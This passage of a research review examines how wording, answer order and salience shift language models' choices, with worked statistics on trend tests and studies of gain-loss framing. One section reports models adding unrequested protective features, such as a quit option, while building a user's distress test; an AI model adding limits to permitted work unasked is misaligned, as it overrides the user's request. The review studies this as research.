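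But the descriptions were unrelated to human salience. They also gave the model information, since a recent update may reflect what a team now uses better than an older document does. The four-to-one ratio is therefore not an estimate of how emphasis alone compares with position.

The ratio can also reverse between two models from the same company. Himmelreich gave OpenAI models several versions of the trolley problem in March 2026, with 100 answers for each version. The original prompt only mentions the problem by name, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and requests an answer of "Yes or No". One variant asks for "No or Yes", another describes the scenario in full, and a third asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. The table gives the share of "Yes" answers:

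| Model | Original | Reversed answers | Full description | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the order of the answers did not change GPT-4o's rate, while either change of wording raised it by about 85 percentage points. For GPT-4o-mini, only the order changed the rate, but the rate was already 100%, so the other wordings could not raise it.

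The 85-point difference reflects more than framing. With the original prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, and its clear answers were split almost evenly between "Yes" and "No". The new wording mainly got it to answer. It also changed the question, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. Refusals can also depend on the order of the answer options. On the related footbridge problem, where saving five people means pushing someone to their death, o3-mini refused 86% of the time with "Yes or No" and 52% with "No or Yes". A study that discarded refusals would miss this order effect.

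GPT-4o's answers changed even when the prompt did not. It answered "Yes" to the original prompt 30% of the time on 5 March and 14% of the time nine days later. This change was larger than any caused by reversing the answers in the trolley test. If a researcher collects responses to each wording at different times, such drift can be mistaken for a framing effect, so it is safer to mix all versions in the same session.

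The order of the options can have a very large effect on a model's choice about a life. In 2025, an independent tester asked GPT-4o-mini whether it would prefer that a Muslim person be saved from a terminal illness or that the model itself receive $30. The probability of choosing the life was 32% when the life was listed first and 99.999% when the money was. The difference is about 12 log-odds, far more than any average framing effect discussed so far.

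The tester then rewrote the options to state what would happen to both the person and the money under each. With this wording, the model chose to save the life with a probability above 99.9% in both orders. This suggests that the position effect depended on an ambiguity in the original prompt, which could be read as asking which piece of news the model would rather hear. The original result also varied between runs. Another researcher ran the original prompt and found a probability above 95% for saving the life. When the tester repeated it, the probabilities sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. The reversal is better evidence that single prompts can be unreliable than it is of how GPT-4o-mini makes this choice.

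Position also influenced choices more than the candidates' gender did. When Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose between a man's and a woman's résumé at temperature zero, it picked the woman 54.8% of the time. It picked the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, only slightly less than the 93.6% when both candidates were the same gender. Gender is a fact about the candidates and not a framing, but the result shows how a position effect can hide a small preference between people.

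### Why no single ratio holds

These results give very different answers to the question of which effect is larger:

| Study and model | Change in wording | Effect of wording | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch, Gemma 4-e4b | Official guideline or recent update | 2.11 log-odds | 0.53 log-odds |
| Huang, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Approve" or "oppose" | 70 points | 21 points |
| Huang, Claude Haiku 4.5 | "Approve" or "oppose" | 40 points | 33 points |
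| Himmelreich, GPT-4o | "Should I" or "morally permissible" | 85 points | 0 points |
| Himmelreich, GPT-4o-mini | "Should I" or "morally permissible" | 0 points | 12 points |

None of these rows compares an abstract description with a human-salient one. The wording changes also differ considerably from each other, which explains part of the variation.

The ratio would vary even with a single kind of framing, because position effects are unstable. In Gemma 4-e4b, the half-effect of position ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 over ten prompt templates that presented the same disagreement. It was larger when the sentences in the two texts differed only in the answer word. Repeating a short phrase such as "is Agile" in both texts roughly halved the effect of the source description, and the ratio fell from about 4 to about 2.5. Fitch therefore warns against treating the ratio as a property of the model.

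The direction of the position effect also varies. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Flash models tended to favour the first of four answers. With five answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or the last. In Huang's yes-or-no test, the Gemini models leaned towards the first answer, and Claude models with a sizeable position effect leaned towards the last. Changing the labels could reverse a model's direction, as it did for Gemini 3.1 FL when A and B replaced "yes" and "no".

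Opposite position effects cancel when researchers average them. If order changes a model's choice on 40% of items, half in favour of the first option and half in favour of the second, its average position effect is zero. The survey of reward modelling therefore describes separate measures. Position consistency is how often a judgement stays the same after a swap, and preference fairness is how evenly the changes are divided between positions. Averages over several models, such as those in *CCD-Bench*, can hide opposite effects in the same way.

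Finally, the ratio of the position effect to the framing effect depends on the scale. In the invented table, where every number is known, the position effect is 4.0 times as large as the framing effect in percentage points and 3.5 times as large in log-odds. Saying that position matters four times as much as framing means little without the model, the prompt, the two wordings and the scale.

### What an average over both orders means

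Researchers who assign utilities to a model (numbers for how much it prefers each outcome) often ask every question with the outcomes in both orders and average the answers. If a model always picks option A, each outcome wins half the time, and these researchers interpret the position effect as indifference in a forced choice.

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. So the model responded to the amounts, and order decided its answer only somewhere between those two sums. The same researchers found that utilities based on both orders predicted the other choices of a wide range of models better than utilities based on one order did.

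The tester who asked GPT-4o-mini about the $30 wondered what would happen if an option's position in the list were treated as an outcome with its own utility. The model might then appear to value a favourable position as much as many dollars or lives, which would make it hard to take the other utilities at face value. One of the researchers replied that the position effect represents indifference, much as a person who doesn't care might always tick A. The tester found this reasonable and was no longer sure that treating position as an outcome was a good idea.

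Indifference would explain why GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between the car and $3,000, but the example doesn't show that the model was indifferent. If it were exactly indifferent, another $100 should be enough to make it choose the money in both orders. If it still answered "A" both times at $3,100, it could hardly be indifferent at both sums while preferring more money to less. A better explanation would be that order outweighs a small preference, as in the fragile preferences for colours. The published sums are too far apart to test this. Better predictions from averaging the two orders don't show which explanation is right either, because averaging removes the effect of order whether the model was indifferent or slightly preferred one option.

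Yin and colleagues argue that averaging over both orders can't reliably correct for order bias, since a strong bias gives every option the same score. This is a serious problem at temperature zero. Their own remedy also averages over both orders, but it uses many answers at a higher temperature. The researchers who assign utilities already use temperature one, usually with ten answers per prompt. For a single pair with 20 answers, ten in each order, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a true rate of 60% would often look like indifference. Fitting many pairs together reduces this error.

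For GPT-4o-mini, the result also depends on the averaging method. The model's probabilities of saving the life were 32% in one order and 99.999% in the other. Their plain average is 66%, a mild preference, while averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 99.5%, a strong one. The plain average is how often the model would save the life if the order were random. The log-odds average estimates the model's preference with the position effect removed, but only if position shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both directions, and it depends heavily on the exact value of a probability very close to 1.

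Some independent evidence suggests that averaged answers carry real information. Huang had models state their decisions in free text, with no listed answers to favour, and used a second model to record which course each had chosen. Across dilemmas, these decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the averaged answers to the counterbalanced questions. Averaging therefore ranks dilemmas in roughly the right order, even for models that respond strongly to the answer format. The average could still miss a small framing effect, so researchers should publish the rate for each order alongside it.

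## Does more salience produce a larger shift?

An experiment with two wordings can show that a model chooses differently when a prompt puts people in view. It can't show whether the shift grows as the people become more prominent, because that takes at least three levels of salience. For the water company's decision, the levels might be:

> Annual mortality among the town's residents rises by 2.

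> Each year, two more residents of the town die.

> Each year, one more resident of the town dies, and so does another.

A pattern is monotone if the choice rate never reverses direction as salience rises from level to level. For example, if a model picks the protective option in 52, 58 and 65 of 100 runs at three successive levels, the pattern is monotone. Claiming that a pattern is monotone differs from claiming that the rate is higher at the last level than at the first, or that it rises in a straight line. The table uses invented counts to show how the three claims differ.

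| Protective choices out of 100 | Higher at the end than at the start | Monotone | Close to a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 58, 65 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 52, 53, 65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 52, 66, 65 | Yes | No | No |
| 52, 65, 52 | No | No | No |

A researcher who tested only the most abstract and the most vivid wording would find no effect with the counts in the last row, although the middle wording shifts 13 choices in 100.

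Even if more salience always produces a larger shift, there is little reason to expect the relationship to be linear. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums of money (£0.20 to £12 in one task). When the models rated each sum on its own, a curve that flattens as the sums grow, as in prospect theory, fitted the ratings of all nine post-trained models much better than a straight line did. The models were rating amounts rather than choosing between wordings, but salience could also have diminishing effects.

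### Ranking the levels before seeing the choices

Wordings are harder to rank by salience than sums of money are by size, because salience has several components, such as concreteness and closeness to the reader, and a wording can have more of one and less of another. A researcher who ranks three wordings after seeing the model's choices can make any three rates form a monotone pattern. Three levels have six possible orders, so if wording has no effect, the rates fall in the predicted order one time in six. If the researcher is free to swap two neighbouring levels, the chance rises to one in three.

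The researcher should therefore ask independent raters how strongly each version draws attention to the people affected, and publish the ranking before running the model. The raters shouldn't know the hypothesis or see any of the model's choices. Whoever wrote the versions is a poor judge of how vivid they are, having intended one to be more vivid.

The vividness test in FRAGILE has only two levels, so it can't show whether more vividness would have more effect. Hwang and colleagues intended to have more levels, but they used the original wording as the low level because raters couldn't tell it apart from a version written to be low in vividness.

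### A trend test on three levels

The Cochran-Armitage test is a common way to test whether a proportion rises across ordered groups. It gives each level a score, here −1, 0 and 1, multiplies each count by its score and adds the results. For counts of 52, 58 and 65, the sum is −52 + 0 + 65 = 13. The test then divides this by the standard deviation the sum would have if wording made no difference. The overall rate is 175 out of 300, or 0.583, and the squared scores add up to 2, so:

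z = 13 / √(100 × 0.583 × 0.417 × 2) = 1.86

The two-sided p-value is 0.06. The one-sided p-value, which counts only shifts in the predicted direction, is 0.03.

If the middle count were 66 instead of 58, the pattern would no longer be monotone, yet z would be 1.88, slightly higher than before. The test multiplies the middle count by zero, so that count affects z only through the overall rate. Comparing 52 with 65 directly gives almost the same z, 1.87. With three equal groups and even spacing, the trend test effectively compares the two end levels and does not test whether the middle level lies between them.

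When the salience scores are unevenly spaced, the middle version's count affects z. If raters had scored the three versions 2, 3 and 7 out of 10, z would be 1.79 for counts of 52, 58 and 65, but only 1.37 for 52, 66 and 65. The middle version's score is close to the abstract version's, so a high rate there weakens the trend. A researcher who chose the spacing after seeing the counts could influence the p-value, which is another reason to collect the ratings first.

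The order of the rates is weak evidence by itself. If the true rates were 52%, 58% and 65%, about two-thirds of experiments with 100 independent answers per level would show them in that order, compared with one-sixth if wording had no effect. The predicted order is therefore about four times as likely with the effect as without it. About a third of experiments would not show that order even though the true rates rise at every step. More levels make the order more informative, because five levels would fall in the predicted order by chance only one time in 120.

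All these figures assume 300 independent answers. In practice, 100 answers might be five samples from each of 20 scenarios, and answers to the same scenario tend to agree. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.5 and each level uses different scenarios, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 100 answers then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, z falls from 1.86 to 1.08, and the two-sided p-value rises to 0.28.

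Using the same 20 scenarios at every level can reverse this loss. If the wording has the same effect in each scenario, the differences between scenarios cancel out and z rises to about 2.6. So the same three percentages can be weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how the researcher assigned scenarios to levels.

### Testing each step

Adjacent contrasts test the order more directly by comparing each level with the next. For rates of 52%, 58% and 65%, the two steps have z values of 0.85 and 1.02, so neither is significant. For 52%, 66% and 65%, the z values are 2.01 and −0.15. Showing that every step goes up requires both contrasts to be significant and positive, which takes far more data than a trend test. A one-sided 5% test needs about 850 independent answers per salience level to have an 80% chance of detecting the step from 52% to 58%.

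An order-restricted model finds the best-fitting set of rates that never falls from one level to the next. For counts of 52, 66 and 65, it averages the last two and gives 52, 65.5 and 65.5. Comparing this fit with a flat line gives a p-value of about 0.025. The same comparison gives 0.06 for counts of 52, 58 and 65, which rise at every step. The p-value is lower for the non-monotone counts because the test assumes that the rate never falls and checks only whether it rises somewhere. To look for a reversal, the researcher has to compare the restricted fit with the raw counts. They differ by half an answer at each of two levels, so the drop from 66 to 65 is no evidence of a reversal.

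*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of the same story, each with the next. A user plans a premature move, such as quitting a job to write full-time with 500 followers and $75 a month in side income, and asks for approval. In the "cold" version, the user gives all the facts in one message. In the "neutral" version, they spread the facts over several messages, and in the "distress" version, they also express burnout and desperation. Six commercial models gave 108 answers to each version, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how strongly each answer endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100.

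The means rose at each step, from 12.2 to 18.6 to 31.5. Adding emotion had a significant effect (p < 0.001), but spreading the facts over several messages did not (p = 0.083). Shin and colleagues infer that emotion is mainly responsible. That is plausible, but the p-value of 0.083 seems to come from a comparison that ignores differences between the language models. Their mixed-effects model, which accounts for those differences, implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for the effect of emotion. If the standard error for spreading the facts over several messages were similar, that 6.4-point effect would be significant too.

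The three versions don't form a scale of salience. One step changes the length of the conversation and the other adds emotion. A desperate user also gives the model new information about their state of mind. When means rise across versions like these, each step needs its own explanation.

### What p = 0.06 permits

A two-sided p-value of 0.06 means that if wording had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 6% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 94% chance that salience matters. With 300 independent answers, the researcher could report that the protective rate was 13 points higher with the most salient wording than with the abstract one, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 26.5 points. That range includes both no effect and a very large one, so it would not be fair to conclude either that more salience makes the model steadily more protective or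 that salience has no effect.

The one-sided value of 0.03 is legitimate only if the researcher chose the direction in advance and would have treated any shift the other way as a null result. Models can plausibly shift the other way, and most researchers would want to know if they did, so they should use the two-sided test. The best response to a borderline result is to collect a new sample whose size is fixed beforehand. Adding runs until p drops below 0.05 makes a false positive much more likely.

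### Five levels of distress

There is little direct evidence on whether more salience produces a larger shift. No published experiment seems to have described one trade-off at several levels, ranked independently from abstract to human-salient, and tested whether choices follow that ranking. Even the evidence from people is weak. Kogut and Ritov's experiment described a sick child in increasing detail, but the amounts people offered were too noisy to establish an order.

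The closest experiment on a model tested whether the model would help another AI agent. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, told Claude Opus 4.8 that its session would end in about 12 minutes and that finishing its own task would take about that long. Opus then received a message from an agent working on a mathematical proof and could reply or continue its own work. The researchers wrote five versions of the message and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the distress in each from 0 to 3.

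| Intended distress | Content of the message | Rating | Claude replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Making steady progress | 1 | 2 of 150 (1.3%) |
| Mild | Slow going, but has probably found a path | 1 | 0 of 150 (0%) |
| Moderate | Not clicking after a long while, now regrouping | 2 | 1 of 150 (0.7%) |
| High | Stuck for hours, frustrated and starting to doubt | 2 | 142 of 150 (94.7%) |
| Extreme | Completely stuck, exhausted and demoralised | 3 | 150 of 150 (100%) |

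The reply rate falls from 1.3% to zero at the second level, so the pattern isn't strictly monotone, but the drop is only two answers and could easily be chance. A trend test on the five levels gives a z of about 23 if every answer is independent. Nearly all of the change occurs between the moderate and high messages, so the rise isn't steady.

Grouping the answers by Haiku's ratings would hide the jump, because Haiku gave the moderate and high messages the same score. The reply rates would then be 0.7%, 47.7% and 100%. The middle figure averages one message that Claude almost always ignored and another that it almost always answered, which makes the rates appear to rise in an almost straight line.

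Cassel and colleagues meant to vary only the emotion in the messages, which all named the same proof, but the messages also differ in whether the agent needs help. The first three suggest that it can continue by itself, while the last two suggest that it may not finish. A model that ignored emotion and helped only agents that seemed unable to continue would produce the same jump. To separate the effects of emotion and need, a researcher could write a distressed message from an agent that has found a path and a calm one from an agent that has run out of ideas. Using several messages at each level would also help, because with only one per level, the jump could depend on a single phrase.

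A smooth average across many scenarios can hide abrupt changes within each one. Suppose a model switches its choice abruptly in each of 20 scenarios, but at different levels of salience. The share of scenarios in which it has switched would rise gradually as salience increases. Researchers should therefore plot each scenario separately before describing the response as proportional to salience.

### Purposes, products and doses of emotion

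In a separate experiment by Cassel and colleagues, a user asked a model to build a test that gives another model an impossible coding task and measures its distress. The experiment varied only the sentence explaining why the user wanted the test. One version gave no reason, another said that distress could make capable AI systems unsafe, and a third said that the user worked on AI welfare and that distress could matter for it.

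Claude voiced concern about the tested model's treatment in 38%, 59% and 98% of builds, respectively. It took some protective action, such as letting the tested model quit, in 51%, 59% and 98%. Kimi K3's rate of voiced concern rose from 15% in the version with no reason to 82% in the version with the welfare reason, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0% to 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced concern in at most 1% of builds and Grok 4.3 in at most 4%, whatever the reason.

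Claude's rates rise at both steps, but the three versions differ in kind, since concern about unsafe systems isn't a weaker form of concern about welfare. The model can also infer from the sentences what the user cares about, and someone who works on AI welfare would probably welcome an option to quit. The results show that a stated purpose can have a large effect on some models, but not what happens when the same facts about a victim become gradually more vivid. The potential victim here is also an AI system whose capacity to suffer is uncertain.

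In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. In the neutral prompt, the user only needed the product. Other prompts added a hedonic cue, such as buying a treat, or a functional cue, such as making an ordinary practical purchase. Every model chose the premium version most often with hedonic cues and least often with functional cues.

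On average, the gap between the functional and neutral rates was 2.8 times as large as the gap between the neutral and hedonic rates, making up about three-quarters of the total. Comparing only neutral and hedonic prompts would have revealed the remaining quarter. However, the functional and hedonic cues push in opposite directions from a midpoint, so the three wordings do not represent increasing amounts of a single cue.

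In another test, Sun and colleagues came closer to varying the dose of salience. They showed seven open-weight models eight example purchases of other products, without revealing what anyone chose, and then asked a neutrally worded question. The number of examples with hedonic cues ranged from zero to eight. The premium rate rose from 49% with none to 74% with eight. They also report that the rate rose by an average of 2.5 points for each 10-point increase in the share of hedonic examples, which matches a straight line between those two rates but doesn't prove that the rate rose at every step. Counting examples puts the levels in order without anyone having to rank them. A study of human salience could use this method by varying how many times a prompt mentions the residents who die, without adding any facts about them.

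Adverbs of degree also have an obvious order. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid" before medical exam questions. Stronger wording caused only modest additional changes in accuracy. The scale is well controlled, but the emotion had no bearing on the answer. An exam question also has one correct option, so the result may not apply to a trade-off in which a model is nearly undecided.

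Activation steering adds an emotional signal directly to a model's internal calculations instead of changing the wording of the prompt. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that stronger signals caused larger shifts in the decisions of many small models, while the Gemma-3 models hardly changed. This makes a graded response to emotion plausible in some models. But researchers set the strength of the signal themselves, and a more vivid description might not strengthen the same signal.

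### Why a rising pattern might turn back

The simplest reason for the effect of salience to flatten is that the choice rate is nearing its ceiling of 100%. If each level of salience adds 0.6 log-odds and the model starts by choosing the protective option 80% of the time, the next two rates are 88% and 93%, so the increase shrinks from 8 points to 5. A strong position effect can leave even less room for the rate to rise. Once the true rate has stopped rising, chance alone will make the next level look lower in about half of experiments. In a shopping test, Sun and colleagues found, as expected, that cues had less effect when the model already had a clear preference under neutral wording.

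Refusals can make the effect appear to reverse even when the model's preference hasn't changed. Suppose a model would choose the protective option in 65 of 100 runs with the most salient wording, but refuses in 30 of them because the description is distressing. If 25 of those refusals replace protective choices and 5 replace choices of the cheaper option, 40 of the remaining 70 answers are protective. A researcher who discards refusals would calculate a rate of 57%, just below the 58% at the middle level, and report that the effect had reversed.

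In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), stronger injections of an emotion steadily shifted answers to the question that checked for that emotion, but at the highest dose only 72% of answers were usable in the gratitude test and 77% in the test on lack of control. If, for example, 43 of 72 usable answers in a forced choice were protective, the rate across all 100 runs could be anywhere from 43% to 71%, depending on the 28 missing answers. Researchers should report the share of usable answers at each dose and calculate this range before interpreting a rise or fall at the highest dose.

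Strong emotional language might also make a model suspect manipulation or become more cautious. In the study of premature decisions, Claude Opus 4.8's average endorsement fell from 10.1 to 6.9 when the user expressed distress, while the other five models became more encouraging. The fall wasn't significant, but Shin and colleagues report that the model treated signs of vulnerability as a reason to be more careful. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that some models began rejecting harmless everyday behaviour after reading narratives meant to distort their moral judgement, while others shifted in both directions. Neither study measured suspicion directly, and a general increase in caution would also explain the answers.

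In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), the option that earned the most points carried a stated pain penalty. As the described pain became worse, Command R+ switched from maximising points to avoiding pain, then returned to maximising points at the highest level, "excruciating". This isn't a framing effect, because more intense pain is a different outcome, and the reason for the reversal is unclear. The reversal is visible only in the rates for the individual levels, because a standard logistic regression with a single slope for intensity produces a curve that can only rise or only fall.

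## Why some models are moved and others are not

The same change of wording can shift one model's choices by 79 percentage points and leave another's almost unchanged. Gain-loss framing is the best case for studying why, because researchers have tested it on many current models and its two versions are easier to match than an abstract description and a human-salient one.

A model that reverses its choice in the disease problem, as people do, might be imitating them. It might also be responding to the words themselves, because "saved" usually appears in text near things people approve of and "die" near things they avoid. Its developers might have trained it not to endorse harm, which would make it less likely to choose a sure option with 400 deaths. Or it might recognise the famous experiment and repeat the published result. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model.

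### Six models and seven cards

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices from models that answered without reasoning first. Their four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 units of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. The sure option saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved all or none of it. Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of the seven available information cards, which covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case.

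The table gives the share choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

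Without cards, every model showed a large effect. Even Gemini's 27-point drop, from 97% to 70%, is a change of 2.6 in log-odds, compared with 2.2 for the students who answered the original disease problem. With cards, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick still had gaps of 28 to 66 points, while the other four models had gaps of 10 points or less.

A model's gap can shrink even if the model remains just as sensitive to wording. Most of the facts on the cards count against the gamble, so reading them moves a model towards the sure option under either wording. Over all versions of the scenarios, including paraphrases, Gemini's gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 with four. But in a regression on the same answers, the effect of loss wording was about 2.1 log-odds in both conditions. The cards seem to have moved Gemini towards 100% for the sure option, where the same effect in log-odds changes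 fewer answers. The format also changed, because a model with cards had to choose which to read before it answered.

Differences between models also depend on the exact wording of the prompts. When GPT-4o-mini could open cards, its framing gap varied by 35 to 48 points between the original wording and two paraphrases. A ranking of models by their sensitivity to gain-loss framing could therefore change with a different set of prompts.

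### What reasoning models resist

Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models, partly because Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. That earlier study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States on three pairs of money gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made nearly the same choices regardless of which option came first and, by the researchers' measure, whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash were sensitive to both.

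The result on order is straightforward, but the framing result is easy to misread because the two versions of each question describe different outcomes. In the gain version of one question, the model chooses between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. In the loss version, it chooses between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. A player who maximises expected payoff should take the gamble in the gain version, where it wins $4,000 on average, and the certain loss in the loss version, where the gamble loses $4,000 on average.

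Ge and colleagues therefore count a model as consistent if its choice reverses:

frame consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the probability of choosing a given option, and the researchers average the differences over all questions. Someone who always takes the certain option scores 0. In the disease problem, 72% of students chose the sure option under one wording and 22% under the other, so they would score 1 − |0.72 − 0.78| = 0.94. This may be why the people in the experiment seemed less influenced by framing than the conversational models, which surprised the researchers. The measure suits money gambles, but a high score doesn't show that a model would ignore the wording of the disease problem.

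Reasoning models choose as if they had calculated expected payoffs. The choices of the three leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who maximises expected payoff, while the correlations for the leading conversational models were below 0.5. Calculating should keep the wording from changing a model's choice whenever one option has the higher expected value. In the disease problem, however, the options have equal expected value, so something else has to determine the choice.

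Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models to find out where the difference comes from. They fitted a form of prospect theory to each model's choices. One number in it measures how reliably the model picks the option it values more, from 0.01 (almost at random) to 1,000 (almost always).

| Model | Gains: conversational | Gains: reasoning | Losses: conversational | Losses: reasoning |
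|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 | 726 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 | 1,000 | 121 | 1,000 |

They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference. The Olmo pair complicates that conclusion, because its developers built the conversational version from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version. That checkpoint already scored 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses. After the first round of conversational training, the scores fell to 309 and 130. A model can apparently learn to calculate and then do it less reliably, so the difference may depend on whether it works through the numbers when it answers.

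The numbers also have to be in the prompt. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, most of the open reasoning models moved far from the payoff-maximising choices. In the deadly vote that Wang and Zhang studied, the best answer depends on a guess about other voters, and answers with visible reasoning still shifted by 25 points between the two wordings.

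### Imitating people

Models learn to predict text, so they tend to reproduce its most frequent patterns of word use, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. If people usually choose the sure option after reading about lives saved, a model that predicts human text well should choose it too. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, where they found attribute framing in GPT-3.5. They reasoned that a language model has no aversion to losses, so patterns in language might be enough to produce framing effects.

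If imitation is the cause, models should become less human-like as their training moves away from predicting text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this by measuring how well models predicted almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants, using transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments. In almost every comparison, base models did better than versions with post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, the fit was 0.11 standard deviations worse after training to follow instructions and 0.14 worse after training to reason.

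These differences are small and averaged over many kinds of task, so they are weak evidence about gain-loss framing in particular. But they fit the results on money gambles, in which reasoning models resembled people even less than conversational models did.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested copying directly by telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B how people had behaved. In one experiment, the prompt described two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had preferred 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, along with similar examples. This doesn't show which currency people like, because 28 is more than 26. Yet both models became more likely to accept a sure payment when it was in the currency people had picked. In every run, GPT-4o treated those choices as a preference for the currency in its written answers.

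Copying was less common when it lowered the expected payoff. In a version where people actually preferred one currency, 37.5% of runs followed that preference when doing so did not reduce the expected payoff, and 17% did when it halved the payoff.

The models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. After reading about an invented experiment with loss-averse participants, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.26 times as heavily as gains when the experiment had 10,583 participants and 1.22 times when it had 43. After reading about people who liked to gamble, the ratio was 1.07 for both sample sizes.

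GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading the abstract of a meta-analysis, even though the paper called loss aversion disproportionate. Its loss aversion figure was 1.09 without an abstract and 1.79 with this one, which reported 1.96 in people. With an abstract reporting 1.07, the figure was 1.04. However, the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so a model that followed instructions had reason to behave like the people in the abstract. All these experiments also described the human behaviour in the prompt, so they make it plausible, but don't show, that models copy biases from their training data.

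If models simply imitated people, their framing effects would also be about as large as people's. Llama 4 Maverick chose the sure option in 84% of answers under gain wording and 5% under loss wording, a much larger difference than among the students. A model could exaggerate human behaviour by giving the most common answer nearly every time, which would turn a 72% majority into almost 100%. Binz and colleagues checked whether more predictable answers could explain the poor fit of post-trained models. These models were also worse at predicting which response a person would give, so more predictable answers can't be the only cause.

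### Associations between words and options

The wording of a prompt could also affect a model's choice even when there is no human choice for the model to copy. A language model represents a word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. If an option's text has an embedding close to that of "good" or "later", the model may be more likely to pick that option when the prompt is a request for something good or an offer of a later date.

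*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* examines this idea with choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. One of its tests, the hidden-zero effect, changes only the description. In an invented example, the usual wording would be:

> $5 today, or $7 in a month.

The other wording states the zeros:

> $5 today and $0 in a month, or $0 today and $7 in a month.

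The models were more patient when the zeros were shown and when the amounts were larger, as people tend to be. In the models' embeddings, large amounts of money lay closer to words about delay and the future than smaller amounts did. These associations might therefore lead a model to favour the later option when the sum is large, before it has compared the payments.

One difference between the models and people was that the models discounted delayed rewards exponentially, so each extra month reduced a reward's value by the same proportion. If that proportion is 20%, a model prefers $100 today to $120 in a month, which is worth $96 to it now, and it still prefers the earlier payment if both are delayed by a year. People's choices fit a hyperbolic curve better, such as amount/(1 + 0.25 × months). On this curve, the $120 is also worth $96 today. But if both payments are delayed by a year, the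 $100 is worth $25 and the $120 is worth $28.24, so the preference switches to the later payment.

The models also did not show a known human response to amounts written with decimals. The study treats this as evidence that they weren't repeating published findings. That inference is fairly weak, because the decimal effect is much less famous than the others and may appear rarely in a model's training data. The link between embeddings and choices is only a correlation. A stronger test would change an option's associations while keeping the money and dates the same, then check whether the choice changes.

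Associations would explain why the effect in gain-loss problems extends beyond human lives. "Lost for certain" sounds unattractive whether it refers to people or equipment, and it applies only to the sure option. Chandramouli and Gernand did find large no-card gaps outside the outbreak scenario. But if the words were enough by themselves, every model should show some effect, unless something else in its training or the prompt outweighed them.

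### Values from post-training

Post-training might add preferences that most people don't have, or strengthen ones they do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found evidence for this in moral dilemmas. Models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they were more likely to endorse doing nothing over acting. The result held in a second study with 474 people and in a third study, with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

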